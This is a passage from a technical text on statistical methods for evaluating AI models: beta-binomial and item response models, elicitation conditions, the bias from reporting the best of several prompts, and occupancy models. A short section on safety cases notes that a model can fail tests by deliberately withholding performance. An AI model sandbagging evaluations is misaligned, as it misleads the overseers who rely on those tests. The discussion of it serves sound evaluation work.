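Even with an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item, repeated attempts often vary more than the binomial allows. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model replaces the binomial with

c ~ BetaBinomial(n, κp, κ(1 − p)),

where p still comes from θ − b. When fitted to a single model, the beta distribution describes all the variation in p between items. Here it describes only what ability and difficulty leave unexplained. The smaller κ is, the more often all the attempts by one model at one item pass or fail together. The correlation between two such attempts is 1/(κ + 1), and the variance of the count is 1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1) times the binomial value.

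*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper, estimates κ at about 6.8 from 50 language models, each given ten runs at finding each of 50 known security flaws. With that κ, the variance of the pass count over ten runs is 2.2 times the binomial value, and the ten runs provide about as much information about ability as 4.6 independent runs. Any number of runs on one flaw would provide no more information than 7.8 independent runs. The researchers chose flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, so κ may be different for an ordinary benchmark.

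In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra parameter improves the fit. Their benchmark consists of 95 publicly disclosed flaws in eight software projects. Ten fairly small models each made eight passes at every flaw, four with a generated security briefing and four without. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at least once, it missed that flaw on at least one other pass.

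The researchers compared four statistical models by expected log predictive density, which is the sum of the log-probabilities a model gives to each count when fitted to the other counts. Higher values are better.

| Statistical model | Difference from the best model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch, beta-binomial | 0 | not applicable |
| Two-parameter, beta-binomial | −5.6 | 6.3 |
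| Two-parameter, binomial | −110.4 | 21.1 |
| Rasch, binomial | −155.0 | 21.4 |

The Rasch beta-binomial model scored 155 points higher than the Rasch binomial, a difference of about seven standard errors. On average, it gave each of the 1,900 left-out counts about 8% more probability. Adding a discrimination parameter for each flaw improved the binomial's score by 45 points but didn't improve the beta-binomial's. Some of the apparent differences in discrimination may therefore have been overdispersion that the binomial couldn't represent.

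Attempts on an item may agree because they share something, such as a stored answer, or because the model is unusually good or bad at that item, and the parameter κ does not distinguish between the two. HoF-Bench provides some evidence for the second explanation. Under the Rasch binomial model, the strongest scanner has the highest p on every flaw, so four passes by it should find at least as many flaws as one pass by each of the four leading scanners. The strongest scanner found 65 in four passes, while the mixed group would find 68 on average. The difference is small and has no error bar, but it is what one would expect if different models miss different flaws.

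AISLE, a company that sells tools for finding such flaws, built HoF-Bench from its own discoveries. An AI judge decided which findings counted, and no human audited its decisions. If the judge made the same error on a particular flaw each time, that could also make repeated passes agree, so κ may partly measure the grading.

Ignoring overdispersion may have little effect on rankings. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted the same kind of model to AIME 2025 and to Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use software tools. The rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. An evaluator using them to judge whether one agent is better than another would therefore be overconfident.

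### Many items and few models

A school test may have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard estimation tools were designed for human testing, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more items, fewer test-takers, and abilities that may be skewed or fall into clusters.

In CWE-bench, each agent made 1,000 attempts but each task received only 44, so ability can be estimated more precisely than difficulty. The standard error of a task's difficulty is at least 0.30, even if every agent has a 50% chance of passing it, and larger for very easy or very hard tasks. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15, the standard error of an agent's ability is about 0.08. Estimating a separate discrimination for every task would mean estimating two parameters per task from the same 44 attempts.

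More attempts by the same agents only partly solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries may reduce noise but do not add independent test-takers. If one agent happens to be bad at a particular task, a thousand more failures will make the task look hard without showing whether other agents would struggle with it. In the paper's simulations, errors in difficulty and discrimination fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, and errors in ability fell in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of items.

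Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each response. On a multiple-choice question, some systems reveal the probability that the model gives to each option. The probability of the correct option is a number between 0 and 1, which they call a fractional response. Their method treats it as if it were a fraction of a pass. For each model and item, let Y be the number of passes plus the sum of any fractional responses, and W the total number of responses of both kinds. The method chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of

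W·log(1 + e^η) − Yη, where η = 1.702·a(θ − b).

The constant 1.702 only changes the units of *a*. When the data are only pass counts, the objective is the usual binomial log-likelihood with its sign reversed. The method requires fractional and pass/fail responses to have the same expected value, but not the same variance.

In the simulations, adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 models with pass/fail responses improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 pass/fail models. But adding a few pass/fail models to 100 fractional ones made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise responses equal weight. Takayama and Shimizu chose the variance of the simulated fractional responses, so the size of the benefit may differ in practice.

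Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public collections of results on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One records the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the other records whether the model's answer was correct at temperature 0. For the 22 models that appear in both, ability estimates tended to be higher from the second collection. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question would score 0.6 in the first collection and 1 in the second. The two kinds of response then have different expected values, which violates the method's main assumption. When they converted the probabilities into pass/fail results by treating the most probable option as the model's answer, much of the overall difference disappeared.

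The combined data cover 6,544 model entries, but there may still be a shortage of models because many entries may be closely related. If so, they carry less information than the same number of independently developed models. In high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band when the researchers plotted ability against average probability.

### Human working time as difficulty

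An evaluator can avoid estimating difficulty from a small group of models by measuring it in some other way. METR's time horizon does this with the time that a person with relevant expertise needs for a task. In its basic form, the model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t),

where t is the human time for the item, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model passes half its attempts at two-hour tasks and 80% at half-hour tasks, because odds of 4 to 1 require t to be a quarter of h.

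Using human time gives the scale a zero and a unit that readers can understand. It also provides a known difficulty for items that no AI model has passed. But β and h will be wrong if human time is a poor guide to how hard items are for AI models. Measuring it is also expensive, since people have to do the tasks.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked whether difficulty estimated from AI results agrees with how long tasks take humans. They fitted a two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks at once, including 170 tasks for which METR had published human times. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with estimated difficulty, and estimated difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A percentage this high is easier to reach when tasks vary widely, and the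 METR tasks range from single-step computer operations to research engineering.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to predict human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, but the predictions explained only 45% of the variance. This test left out challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty estimates are unreliable. The method therefore can't yet predict how long people take on those challenges, which matter most for tracking future progress.

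Liu and colleagues estimate from the abilities of the best models over time that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months. Each unit of ability multiplies the human time by 2.26, so this is a gain of 0.85 units every six months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was about seven months. The two estimates share some data because Liu and colleagues used METR's human times to calibrate the scale, although they describe their result as independent validation.

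METR had run most models several times on each task, but Liu and colleagues recorded a single pass if at least half the attempts passed and a fail otherwise. A model that passed 3 of 8 attempts was recorded the same way as one that passed none. A binomial likelihood would have used the full counts. The table of results was only 51% complete. When the researchers deleted a further 70% of the results at random and refitted the model, the new difficulty estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. However, real gaps are rarely random, because evaluators seldom run old models on new benchmarks.

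### The dispute over a single scale

Supporters value item response models mainly because they allow comparisons between systems that took different tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues that results on different sets of reasoning items can be compared directly. This is true if a single ability determines success on all the items. Critics argue that AI models have several abilities, which can improve separately.

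Some of the evidence for a single scale is indirect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 analysis of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, reports that 1–3% of the questions can predict performance on the whole set. This shows that the questions overlap heavily in what they measure, but not that they measure a single ability, since a small selection could cover several.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains one way in which abilities can combine. In its example, a system can recognise a person by face or by voice, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Psychometricians call such abilities compensatory. If a task needs both abilities, they are noncompensatory, and one way to write the success probability is as a product:

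p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model with a 0.9 chance on the first part and 0.2 on the second passes 18% of the time. Raising the first chance to 0.99 increases the pass rate only to about 20%.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found support for the product formula on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 planning problems. The study tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, under several prompting conditions. Replacing a single ability with two noncompensatory ones raised the accuracy of predictions for left-out results from 84.7% to 86.1% and reduced the average log loss from 0.357 to 0.325.

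They interpret the first ability as working out which actions are possible and what they lead to, and the second as working out which states are reachable at all. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. This difference is harder to reconcile with a single ability than the modest gain in accuracy is, although very hard items may partly explain the small change in the second. When p is 0.01, increasing ability by a whole unit raises p only to 0.03.

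Two of their other arguments are weaker. They report that compensatory abilities fitted little better than a single one, and conclude that the two abilities aren't interchangeable. But their compensatory formula uses only the sum of a model's abilities, which is itself a single number. A proper test would let the weights on the two abilities vary between items. They also cite the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size. Their published values imply a sample size of nine. With ten or more, the single ability would score better on this criterion.

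In CWE-bench, the leading agent varies by class of security weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three of the ten classes outright and GPT-6 Astra leads another three. Each class has 17 to 40 tasks, and the top four agents are within three percentage points of each other overall, so chance alone could cause many of these differences.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@4 gives another test. Under the Rasch model, the more able agent has a higher p on every task, and therefore a higher pass@k for every k. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on pass@1 (64.2% to 57.6%), but DeepSeek is slightly ahead on pass@4 (73.6% to 72.8%). That reversal is only two tasks, well within chance. The narrowing of the gap is more informative, since Astra had mixed results on only 44 tasks and DeepSeek on 92. Such different patterns would be hard to explain under the Rasch model, because both agents faced the same difficulties.

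Estimated abilities also depend on which items the evaluator includes. Liu and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, whereas a similar statistical model from Epoch AI, fitted to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks, put Gemini first. Liu and colleagues suspect the rankings differ because the mix of benchmarks was different. If all the items measured one ability, changing the mix would affect the precision of the estimates but should not favour either AI model.

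Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately instead of using a single scale for the whole benchmark. The evidence that a subject measures a single ability still varied. One underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variance between items in high school psychology, but 21% in high school mathematics. They treat these figures as exploratory because most of the data come from the probability collection.

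When all the models attempted the same items, these disagreements mainly affect how to interpret the ranking. They matter more when the models attempted different items, as C and D did. Suppose C's items are mathematics problems, D's are programming tasks, and the model linking them is a programming specialist. It passes 82% of its attempts at the mathematics and 62% at the programming. The programming tasks now appear 1.0 unit harder than the mathematics instead of 3, D's ability falls from 1.15 to −0.82, and C ranks above D. An evaluator should therefore link the two sets with several models of different kinds and check that they give about the same difference in difficulty. If they don't, the evaluator should report mathematics and programming separately.

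## Separating what a model can do from how it was asked

The joint models described so far attribute every failure to the model's ability θ or the item's difficulty b. But a model can also fail because the prompt left out a file name or the agent lacked a tool. Elicitation difficulty is how much success on an item depends on the right prompt, tools, scaffold or budget. A proof that a model gets wrong however it is prompted has high difficulty but low elicitation difficulty. A coded message that the model can decode only by running a program has high elicitation difficulty. In an evaluation without tools, the model fails both items, so they look equally hard.

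### Adding the condition to the joint model

For model i, item j and elicitation condition e, an evaluator can extend the Rasch model's θ − b to

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ(i) − b(j) + γ(e) + u(i, e) + v(j, e).

Here γ is the average effect of the condition over all models and items. The interaction u is how much more the condition helps this model than the average model, and v is how much more it helps on this item than on the average item. All three terms are zero for a reference condition, such as a plain prompt, so b(j) is the item's difficulty under that condition. Switching from the reference condition to condition e adds γ(e) + v(j, e) to an average model's log-odds of passing item j, and this gain measures the item's elicitation difficulty.

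Suppose a model passes an item in 1 of 20 attempts with a plain prompt and in 12 of 20 with a tool. The log-odds of success rise from −2.94 to 0.41, a gain of about 3.35, which multiplies the odds by 28.5. The same gain would raise a 50% pass rate on another item to 97%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a single pass with the plain prompt. Its standard error is √(1/1 + 1/19 + 1/12 + 1/8), or 1.12, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 5.6. One more pass with the plain prompt would have reduced the gap to 2.60.

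With only one model and one item, the gap of 3.35 is also the sum of γ, u and v. The tool may help with everything, this model may be unusually good at using it, or this item may need it. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to run other items and other models with and without the tool.

### Why each item needs more than one condition

If each item has results under only one condition, its difficulty and elicitation difficulty are confounded. Adding 1 to both b(j) and v(j, e) leaves every success probability unchanged, so more attempts or more models would not separate them. A crossed design, in which every item runs under every condition, does. Here are the item from the example and a second item, with 20 attempts per cell by the same model.

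| Item | Plain prompt | With the tool | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/20 | 12/20 | 3.35 |
| Second | 1/20 | 2/20 | 0.75 |

An evaluator with only the plain-prompt results would estimate the same difficulty for both items, while one with only the tool results would estimate the second to be 2.6 units harder. With both columns, an evaluator can see that the first item mostly needs the tool and the second is hard either way. The gap between the columns averages 2.05 units, and the items' interactions with the tool are +1.30 and −1.30.

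Interactions take a lot of data to estimate because they are differences between differences. The two gaps differ by 2.60 with a standard error of 1.69, so even this contrast could be due to chance. With 200 attempts per cell and the same pass rates, the standard error would be 0.54.

Testing only some of the items under both conditions would take fewer runs. That is enough to estimate γ if the condition helps equally on every item, but the evaluator must then assume that all items have the same elicitation difficulty.

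### HiBayES and the joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For the part on hacking, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from a similar benchmark, Intercode. They ran ten attempts at each task at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and tools for running Python code and Bash commands. They then varied the temperature, token limit, prompt and tools one at a time.

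They analysed the results with HiBayES, the UK institute's framework for hierarchical models. A hierarchical model gives each task its own effect, but assumes that the effects for one benchmark come from a common distribution, and estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the tasks. The estimate for a task is then a compromise between its own results and the benchmark's average, roughly

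(x/s² + m/τ²)/(1/s² + 1/τ²),

where x is the log-odds from the task's own counts, s is the standard error of x, m is the benchmark's mean and τ is the standard deviation between tasks. Suppose m is −1 and τ is 1. A task with 8 passes in 10 attempts gets an estimated success probability of 61% instead of 80%. With 80 passes in 100, the estimate is 78%, because the task's own results now count for much more. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

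The version that fitted best was a beta-binomial model with tasks grouped by benchmark. It had terms for the AI model, token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, and an interaction between AI model and temperature. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, with Cybench much harder than Intercode. Neither the prompt nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect. Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two names, contradicting its own analysis.)

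Python was still installed after the testers removed the Python tool, and the agents often ran it from Bash. Without the tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a missing tool might matter much more under a tight token limit. The testers could not detect such an effect because they never changed the tools and the token limit together.

The model that fitted best also has no interaction between task and tool, or between task and prompt. It estimates each tool's average effect over tasks, which could be small even if a few tasks were impossible without that tool. The same tasks ran with and without each tool, so the data could in principle reveal such tasks, but ten attempts per cell are few for estimating an interaction. A prior like the one the analysts gave the interaction they did include would make this harder still. Its standard deviation was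 0.5, so an effect as large as the 1.30 in the example above would be 2.6 standard deviations from its centre.

Model F was less sensitive to temperature than Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest that this may be because Model F ran with two further settings, absent for Model E, that prevent it from choosing very unlikely words. Since neither model was also run with the other's settings, we can't tell from the results whether the difference comes from the models or the settings.

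Internet access is another condition that the testers did not vary. Both models failed all ten attempts at one Intercode task. In a failed attempt that the testers examined, the agent could not download a file from inside the test environment, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged internet failures in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks with pass rates below 50%, and in very few of the easier ones. Some pass rates may therefore be low because the agents lacked internet access, not because the tasks are difficult. Agents may also try to download more things when they are stuck. Rerunning the hard tasks with internet access would help determine how much it affects the pass rates.

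In another task, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute 4 failures in 10 attempts to this mistake alone.

Model E reached the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. By contrast, Bulut found that Ministral-3's failures at 1,024 tokens came mostly from the limit. An evaluator has to raise the limit to tell these cases apart, because counting how often attempts reach it doesn't show whether it caused the failures.

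### Models and scaffolds

Public leaderboards for coding agents list results for a language model working in a particular scaffold, and different leaderboards rarely have the same pairs. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined four coding benchmarks by giving the model and the scaffold separate abilities:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b.

The scaffold's ability corresponds to γ, and the formula has no interaction terms. A good scaffold therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds for every model and every task, so the formula can't represent a task that is easy in one scaffold and nearly impossible in another.

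Ge and colleagues tested the formula on model-scaffold pairs that they had left out of the fit, although the fit included each model and each scaffold in other pairs. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Benchmark | Each task's average success rate | Model and scaffold abilities | Fit that included the left-out results |
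|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

The formula predicts new combinations well, which is useful when testing every pair is impractical. That accuracy is weaker evidence that interactions are absent. In a separate test on SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, and letting some models benefit more than others from a good scaffold also gave 0.939. Using only the larger of the two abilities still gave 0.937, even though a better scaffold often makes no difference under that rule. Since AUC barely changes between adding the abilities and using only the larger one, it would probably miss a modest interaction too.

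The leaderboards are also far from a crossed design. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, and Ge and colleagues say they can't accurately estimate the abilities of many of these. When a scaffold has run with just one model, its estimate includes anything unusual about how the two work together. The estimate also tends to be higher when that model is stronger.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more convincing. Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, has a surprisingly low estimated ability of −0.71. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in four other scaffolds than in Claude Code, which supports the low estimate, at least for that model. Ge and colleagues warn that estimating model and scaffold abilities separately may stop working as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

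### The best of ten prompts

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may try several prompts and report the best result. This score is biased upwards. Suppose ten prompts are equivalent, each with a true success probability of 0.30, and the model makes ten attempts with each. The highest of the ten observed rates will be about 0.53 on average, and in 80% of such tests it will be at least 0.50.

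| Equivalent prompts tested | Average best rate, 10 attempts each | Average best rate, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Reporting only the best of several equivalent prompts inflates a model's pass rate by roughly d·√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate, n is the number of attempts with each prompt, and d is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If p is 0.30 and each prompt gets ten attempts at an item, a laboratory that tries ten prompts will report a pass rate on that item 23 percentage points higher, on average, than a laboratory that tries one. The bias is smaller when the evaluator chooses one prompt for a whole benchmark. With 100 such items and ten attempts at each, the best of ten prompts has an average pass rate of 0.32.

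The remedy is to choose a prompt from the first results, then make fresh attempts with it and report only those. In the example, the fresh attempts average 0.30. Combining ten fresh attempts with the original ten isn't enough, because the combined rate would still average about 0.41. If the prompts really differ, the fresh attempts still give an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt, but that prompt may not be the best one, so the estimate will tend to be a little below the best prompt's true rate.

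An evaluator who tuned the wording on particular items needs fresh items to test whether it works on others. The same bias arises when an evaluator chooses a scaffold, tool or temperature using the scored items. Seah and colleagues recommend choosing each model's settings with a quick sweep over a few representative tasks before the full evaluation. This avoids the bias if the evaluator excludes those tasks from the final score.

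### PromptEval and the spread over prompts

An evaluator can estimate how scores vary over many reasonable prompts instead of looking for the best one. Running every prompt on every question takes a lot of compute, so PromptEval (Maia Polo et al., 2024) runs only a sample of the prompt and question pairs and fits an item response model with an effect for each prompt and each question. A second version also uses information about the prompts and questions, such as embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers.

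Tironi and colleagues applied their beta mixture to the same problem. They let the success probability vary across prompts instead of items, and treated all the questions as equally hard. They compared the methods on existing tables of results for MMLU, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and LMentry (a set of elementary language tasks), each covering 100 to 265 prompts. They measured error as the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimated distribution of prompt scores and the distribution in the full table.

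| Benchmark | Pairs observed | PromptEval, results only | PromptEval, with embeddings and similar data | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 8.53 | 5.90 | 3.68 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 3.11 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| BBH | 300 | 8.67 | 3.70 | 5.25 |
| BBH | 1,500 | 4.76 | 2.06 | 2.60 |
| LMentry | 300 | 8.91 | 5.51 | 6.58 |
| LMentry | 1,500 | 4.84 | 5.08 | 3.20 |

The beta mixture beat the results-only version of PromptEval at all five sample sizes on all three benchmarks, even though it ignores question difficulty. The small samples may explain this. With 300 pairs and 100 prompts, there are only three answers per prompt, which is very little data for estimating a separate effect for every prompt and question. The PromptEval version with extra data beat the mixture on BBH at all five sample sizes and on MMLU from 900 pairs upwards, so information about the wording can improve the estimates.

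Part of the spread in the full tables is noise. Each prompt has one answer per question, so even equivalent prompts would get different scores. If each of 100 questions had a success probability of 0.5, the scores of equivalent prompts would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 100 such prompts would score about 63%. Tironi and colleagues say that their test measures agreement with these observed scores, not with the underlying success probabilities.

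PromptEval summarises the distribution of benchmark scores across prompts by its percentiles. An evaluator could report the median as the result of a typical prompt and the 95th percentile as the result of a good one. Unlike the maximum, the 95th percentile doesn't rise simply because someone tried more prompts. But each score is an average over questions, so the percentiles show how much the choice of prompt matters for the benchmark as a whole, not which questions depend on it. To find those questions, the evaluator needs repeated attempts at the same question with different prompts.

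### Partial credit on tasks that agents rarely finish

If an agent almost never completes a task, ten attempts will usually give no passes, whatever the prompt. Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate such low success probabilities from easier versions of the task. In one, the milestone method, the evaluator splits the task into stages, estimates the agent's chance of completing each stage once the earlier ones are done, and multiplies these chances. If a task has four stages and the chance is 0.3 at each, the overall chance is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Ten attempts at the whole task would all fail 92% of the time, but ten attempts at each stage would usually produce some passes at every stage.

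In the other method, expert best-of-N, a human expert guides the agent by choosing among its proposed actions. The evaluator then applies a correction to estimate how often the agent would succeed alone.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that both methods had lower variance than counting successes but were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. For example, an agent may reach the goal without passing one of the milestones.

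Expert best-of-N underestimated success on every task, and by a larger margin, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the correction. Suppose, for example, that an expert chooses one of ten actions at each of three steps, and the evaluator counts each choice as a 1-in-10 chance. The estimated chance of success is then 1 in 1,000. If five of the ten actions would have worked at each step, the agent's real chance was 1 in 8.

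Milestones and expert guidance are both elicitation conditions, and success under them is evidence about what the agent can do with that help. Using that success to estimate how often the agent would succeed without help requires further assumptions. In these tests, those assumptions were wrong and made dangerous capabilities look rarer than they are.

### Arguing that a model is unable

Evaluators cannot tell from pass counts alone whether a model is withholding its performance or is unable to do the task, because in either case it can fail under every condition they try. A developer who claims inability therefore also needs other evidence, usually presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

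*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The model must be unable to do so even without any safeguards, so refusals don't count as inability. The developer starts from particular threats, such as a non-expert finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and chooses test tasks to stand in for them. The developer then has to give evidence that the tasks and test conditions represent real use and that the evaluation followed best practice.

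The template also asks developers to list "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One would be that the model withheld performance. Another would be that the evaluator used a poor prompt, scaffold or budget, and a crossed design that varies all three would help to address it.

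## Telling inability from missed detection with models from ecology

After a developer has tried several prompts, scaffolds and budgets, there will usually still be some items that the model has never passed. The model may be unable to solve some of them, but it may pass others, say, once in ten attempts and have happened to fail every time. Ecologists have the same problem when nobody hears a toad at a pond, and they use occupancy models to estimate how many such ponds do have toads. The formulas would need little change for AI evaluations, though this use is a possibility and not an established practice.

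### Toads at Maryland wetlands

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) described the basic occupancy model in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*. Observers visit each of J sites n times in a season and record whether they detect the species on each visit. The model's two unknowns are ψ, the probability that the species is present at a site, and p, the probability of detecting it on a single visit if it is there.

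Suppose that observers make five visits to a site and detect the species on the second and fourth. The species must be present, so the probability of this record is ψp²(1 − p)³. If they never detect it, either they missed it five times or it was absent, and the probability is

ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ).

Multiplying these probabilities over all sites gives the likelihood. If S is the number of sites with at least one detection and d is the total number of detections,

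L(ψ, p) = ψ^S · p^d · (1 − p)^(nS − d) × [ψ(1 − p)^n + 1 − ψ]^(J − S).

The ecologist chooses the values of ψ and p that maximize L. Repeat visits make it possible to estimate the two separately. If observers detect the species on most visits to the sites where they find it at least once, p is high, and they have probably missed it at few other sites.

MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads for three minutes after sundown at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, but the model estimated that 49% of sites had toads, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, a small frog, the model estimated 85%, barely more than the 83% of sites where volunteers heard them.

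The toad sites had between 2 and 58 visits each. The model can handle this unequal effort because a visit that nobody made adds nothing to the likelihood. Ecologists can also let ψ depend on fixed features of the site, such as whether it is a pond or a marsh, and let p depend on conditions at each visit. For spring peepers, letting p vary with air temperature greatly improved the fit.

The method assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey, that observers never record a species that is absent, and that detections at different sites are independent. It also assumes that all sites have the same ψ and p, apart from differences that the recorded features explain.

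MacKenzie and colleagues tested the estimates on simulated data that met these assumptions. With five or more visits, the estimates of ψ were roughly unbiased when p was at least 0.3. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5 for the estimates to be roughly unbiased. When p was low, the estimate of ψ sometimes reached 1 and its estimated standard error became very small, which made a poor estimate look precise. They advise caution when the estimate of ψ is close to 1, p is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits.

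### Sites as items and visits as attempts

| Ecology | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Site | Item |
| Visit | Attempt |
| Species | AI model |
| Presence at a site | Solvability of an item by that model |
| Detection on a visit | Pass |
| Habitat of a site | Feature of an item, such as its subject |
| Weather on a visit | Setting of an attempt, such as its token limit |

After this translation, ψ is the share of items that the AI model can solve, and p is its success probability on each of them. Its success probability on the remaining items is zero. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, show that the occupancy model is equivalent to a mixture in which the detection probability is p at some sites and 0 at the others. It is also called a zero-inflated binomial model, because it produces more zeros than a binomial with a single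 p.

The assumption that sites don't change becomes an assumption that the AI model doesn't change. If the provider updates the model or the evaluator adds a tool partway through the evaluation, unsolvable items could become solvable. If a higher token limit only makes success more likely on items that were already solvable, the evaluator can model it as an effect on p. If it makes more items solvable, it changes ψ, and the evaluator has to estimate ψ separately for each limit.

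Solvability is also less clear-cut than presence. A toad is either at the pond or not, but a language model that samples from its full range of outputs gives every string of tokens some probability, so its chance of a correct answer may be one in a trillion rather than zero. "Unsolvable" then has to mean that p is too small to matter, and dividing items into solvable and unsolvable is an approximation. The unsolvable group will also include any broken items the evaluator missed.

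### Fifty unpassed items out of a hundred

Suppose that an AI model makes five attempts at each of 100 items. It passes 50 items at least once, and it has 90 passes in all. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, give the equations for the maximum likelihood estimates, which in the notation above are

p/(1 − (1 − p)^n) = d/(nS), and ψ = S/(J × [1 − (1 − p)^n]).

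The right side of the first equation is 90/250, or 0.36. This is the pass rate on items with at least one pass, and it overstates p because it leaves out solvable items that the model failed five times. Solving the equation gives p ≈ 0.30. The model's chance of passing a solvable item at least once in five attempts is therefore 1 − 0.70^5 ≈ 0.83. This means the 50 passed items are about 83% of the solvable ones, so ψ ≈ 0.60.

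By this estimate, about 10 of the 50 unpassed items are solvable and 40 are not. For any one of them, Bayes' theorem gives

P(solvable | no passes) = ψ(1 − p)^5/[ψ(1 − p)^5 + 1 − ψ] ≈ 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

Five more failures on the same item would lower this probability to about 4%. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of ψ is about 0.07, so the solvable share could easily be 0.50 or 0.70.

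The estimate of ψ depends on both the number of passes and how they are spread across items. If every item had p = 0.18, the model would average 90 passes in 500 attempts and would fail all five attempts on an average of 0.82^5, or 37%, of the items. If only 37 items had no passes, chance alone could explain all of them, and the estimate would be 1. At the other extreme, if all 90 passes came from 18 items that the model passed every time, the estimate would be 0.18.

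### When success probabilities differ

The estimate of 0.60 assumes that all solvable items have the same p. If instead every item is solvable and p varies across items according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.756 and 3.444, the expected results are again 50 items passed at least once and 90 passes in total.

| Passes in five attempts | 60% solvable, p = 0.30 | All solvable, p follows the beta distribution |
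|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 21.7 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Under the first model, 40 items will remain unsolved after any number of attempts, while under the second only about 7 would remain after 100 attempts at each item. Yet the expected counts differ by fewer than five items in every row. In a typical sample of 100 items, the data would be only about six to nine times as probable under the true model as under the other, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence.

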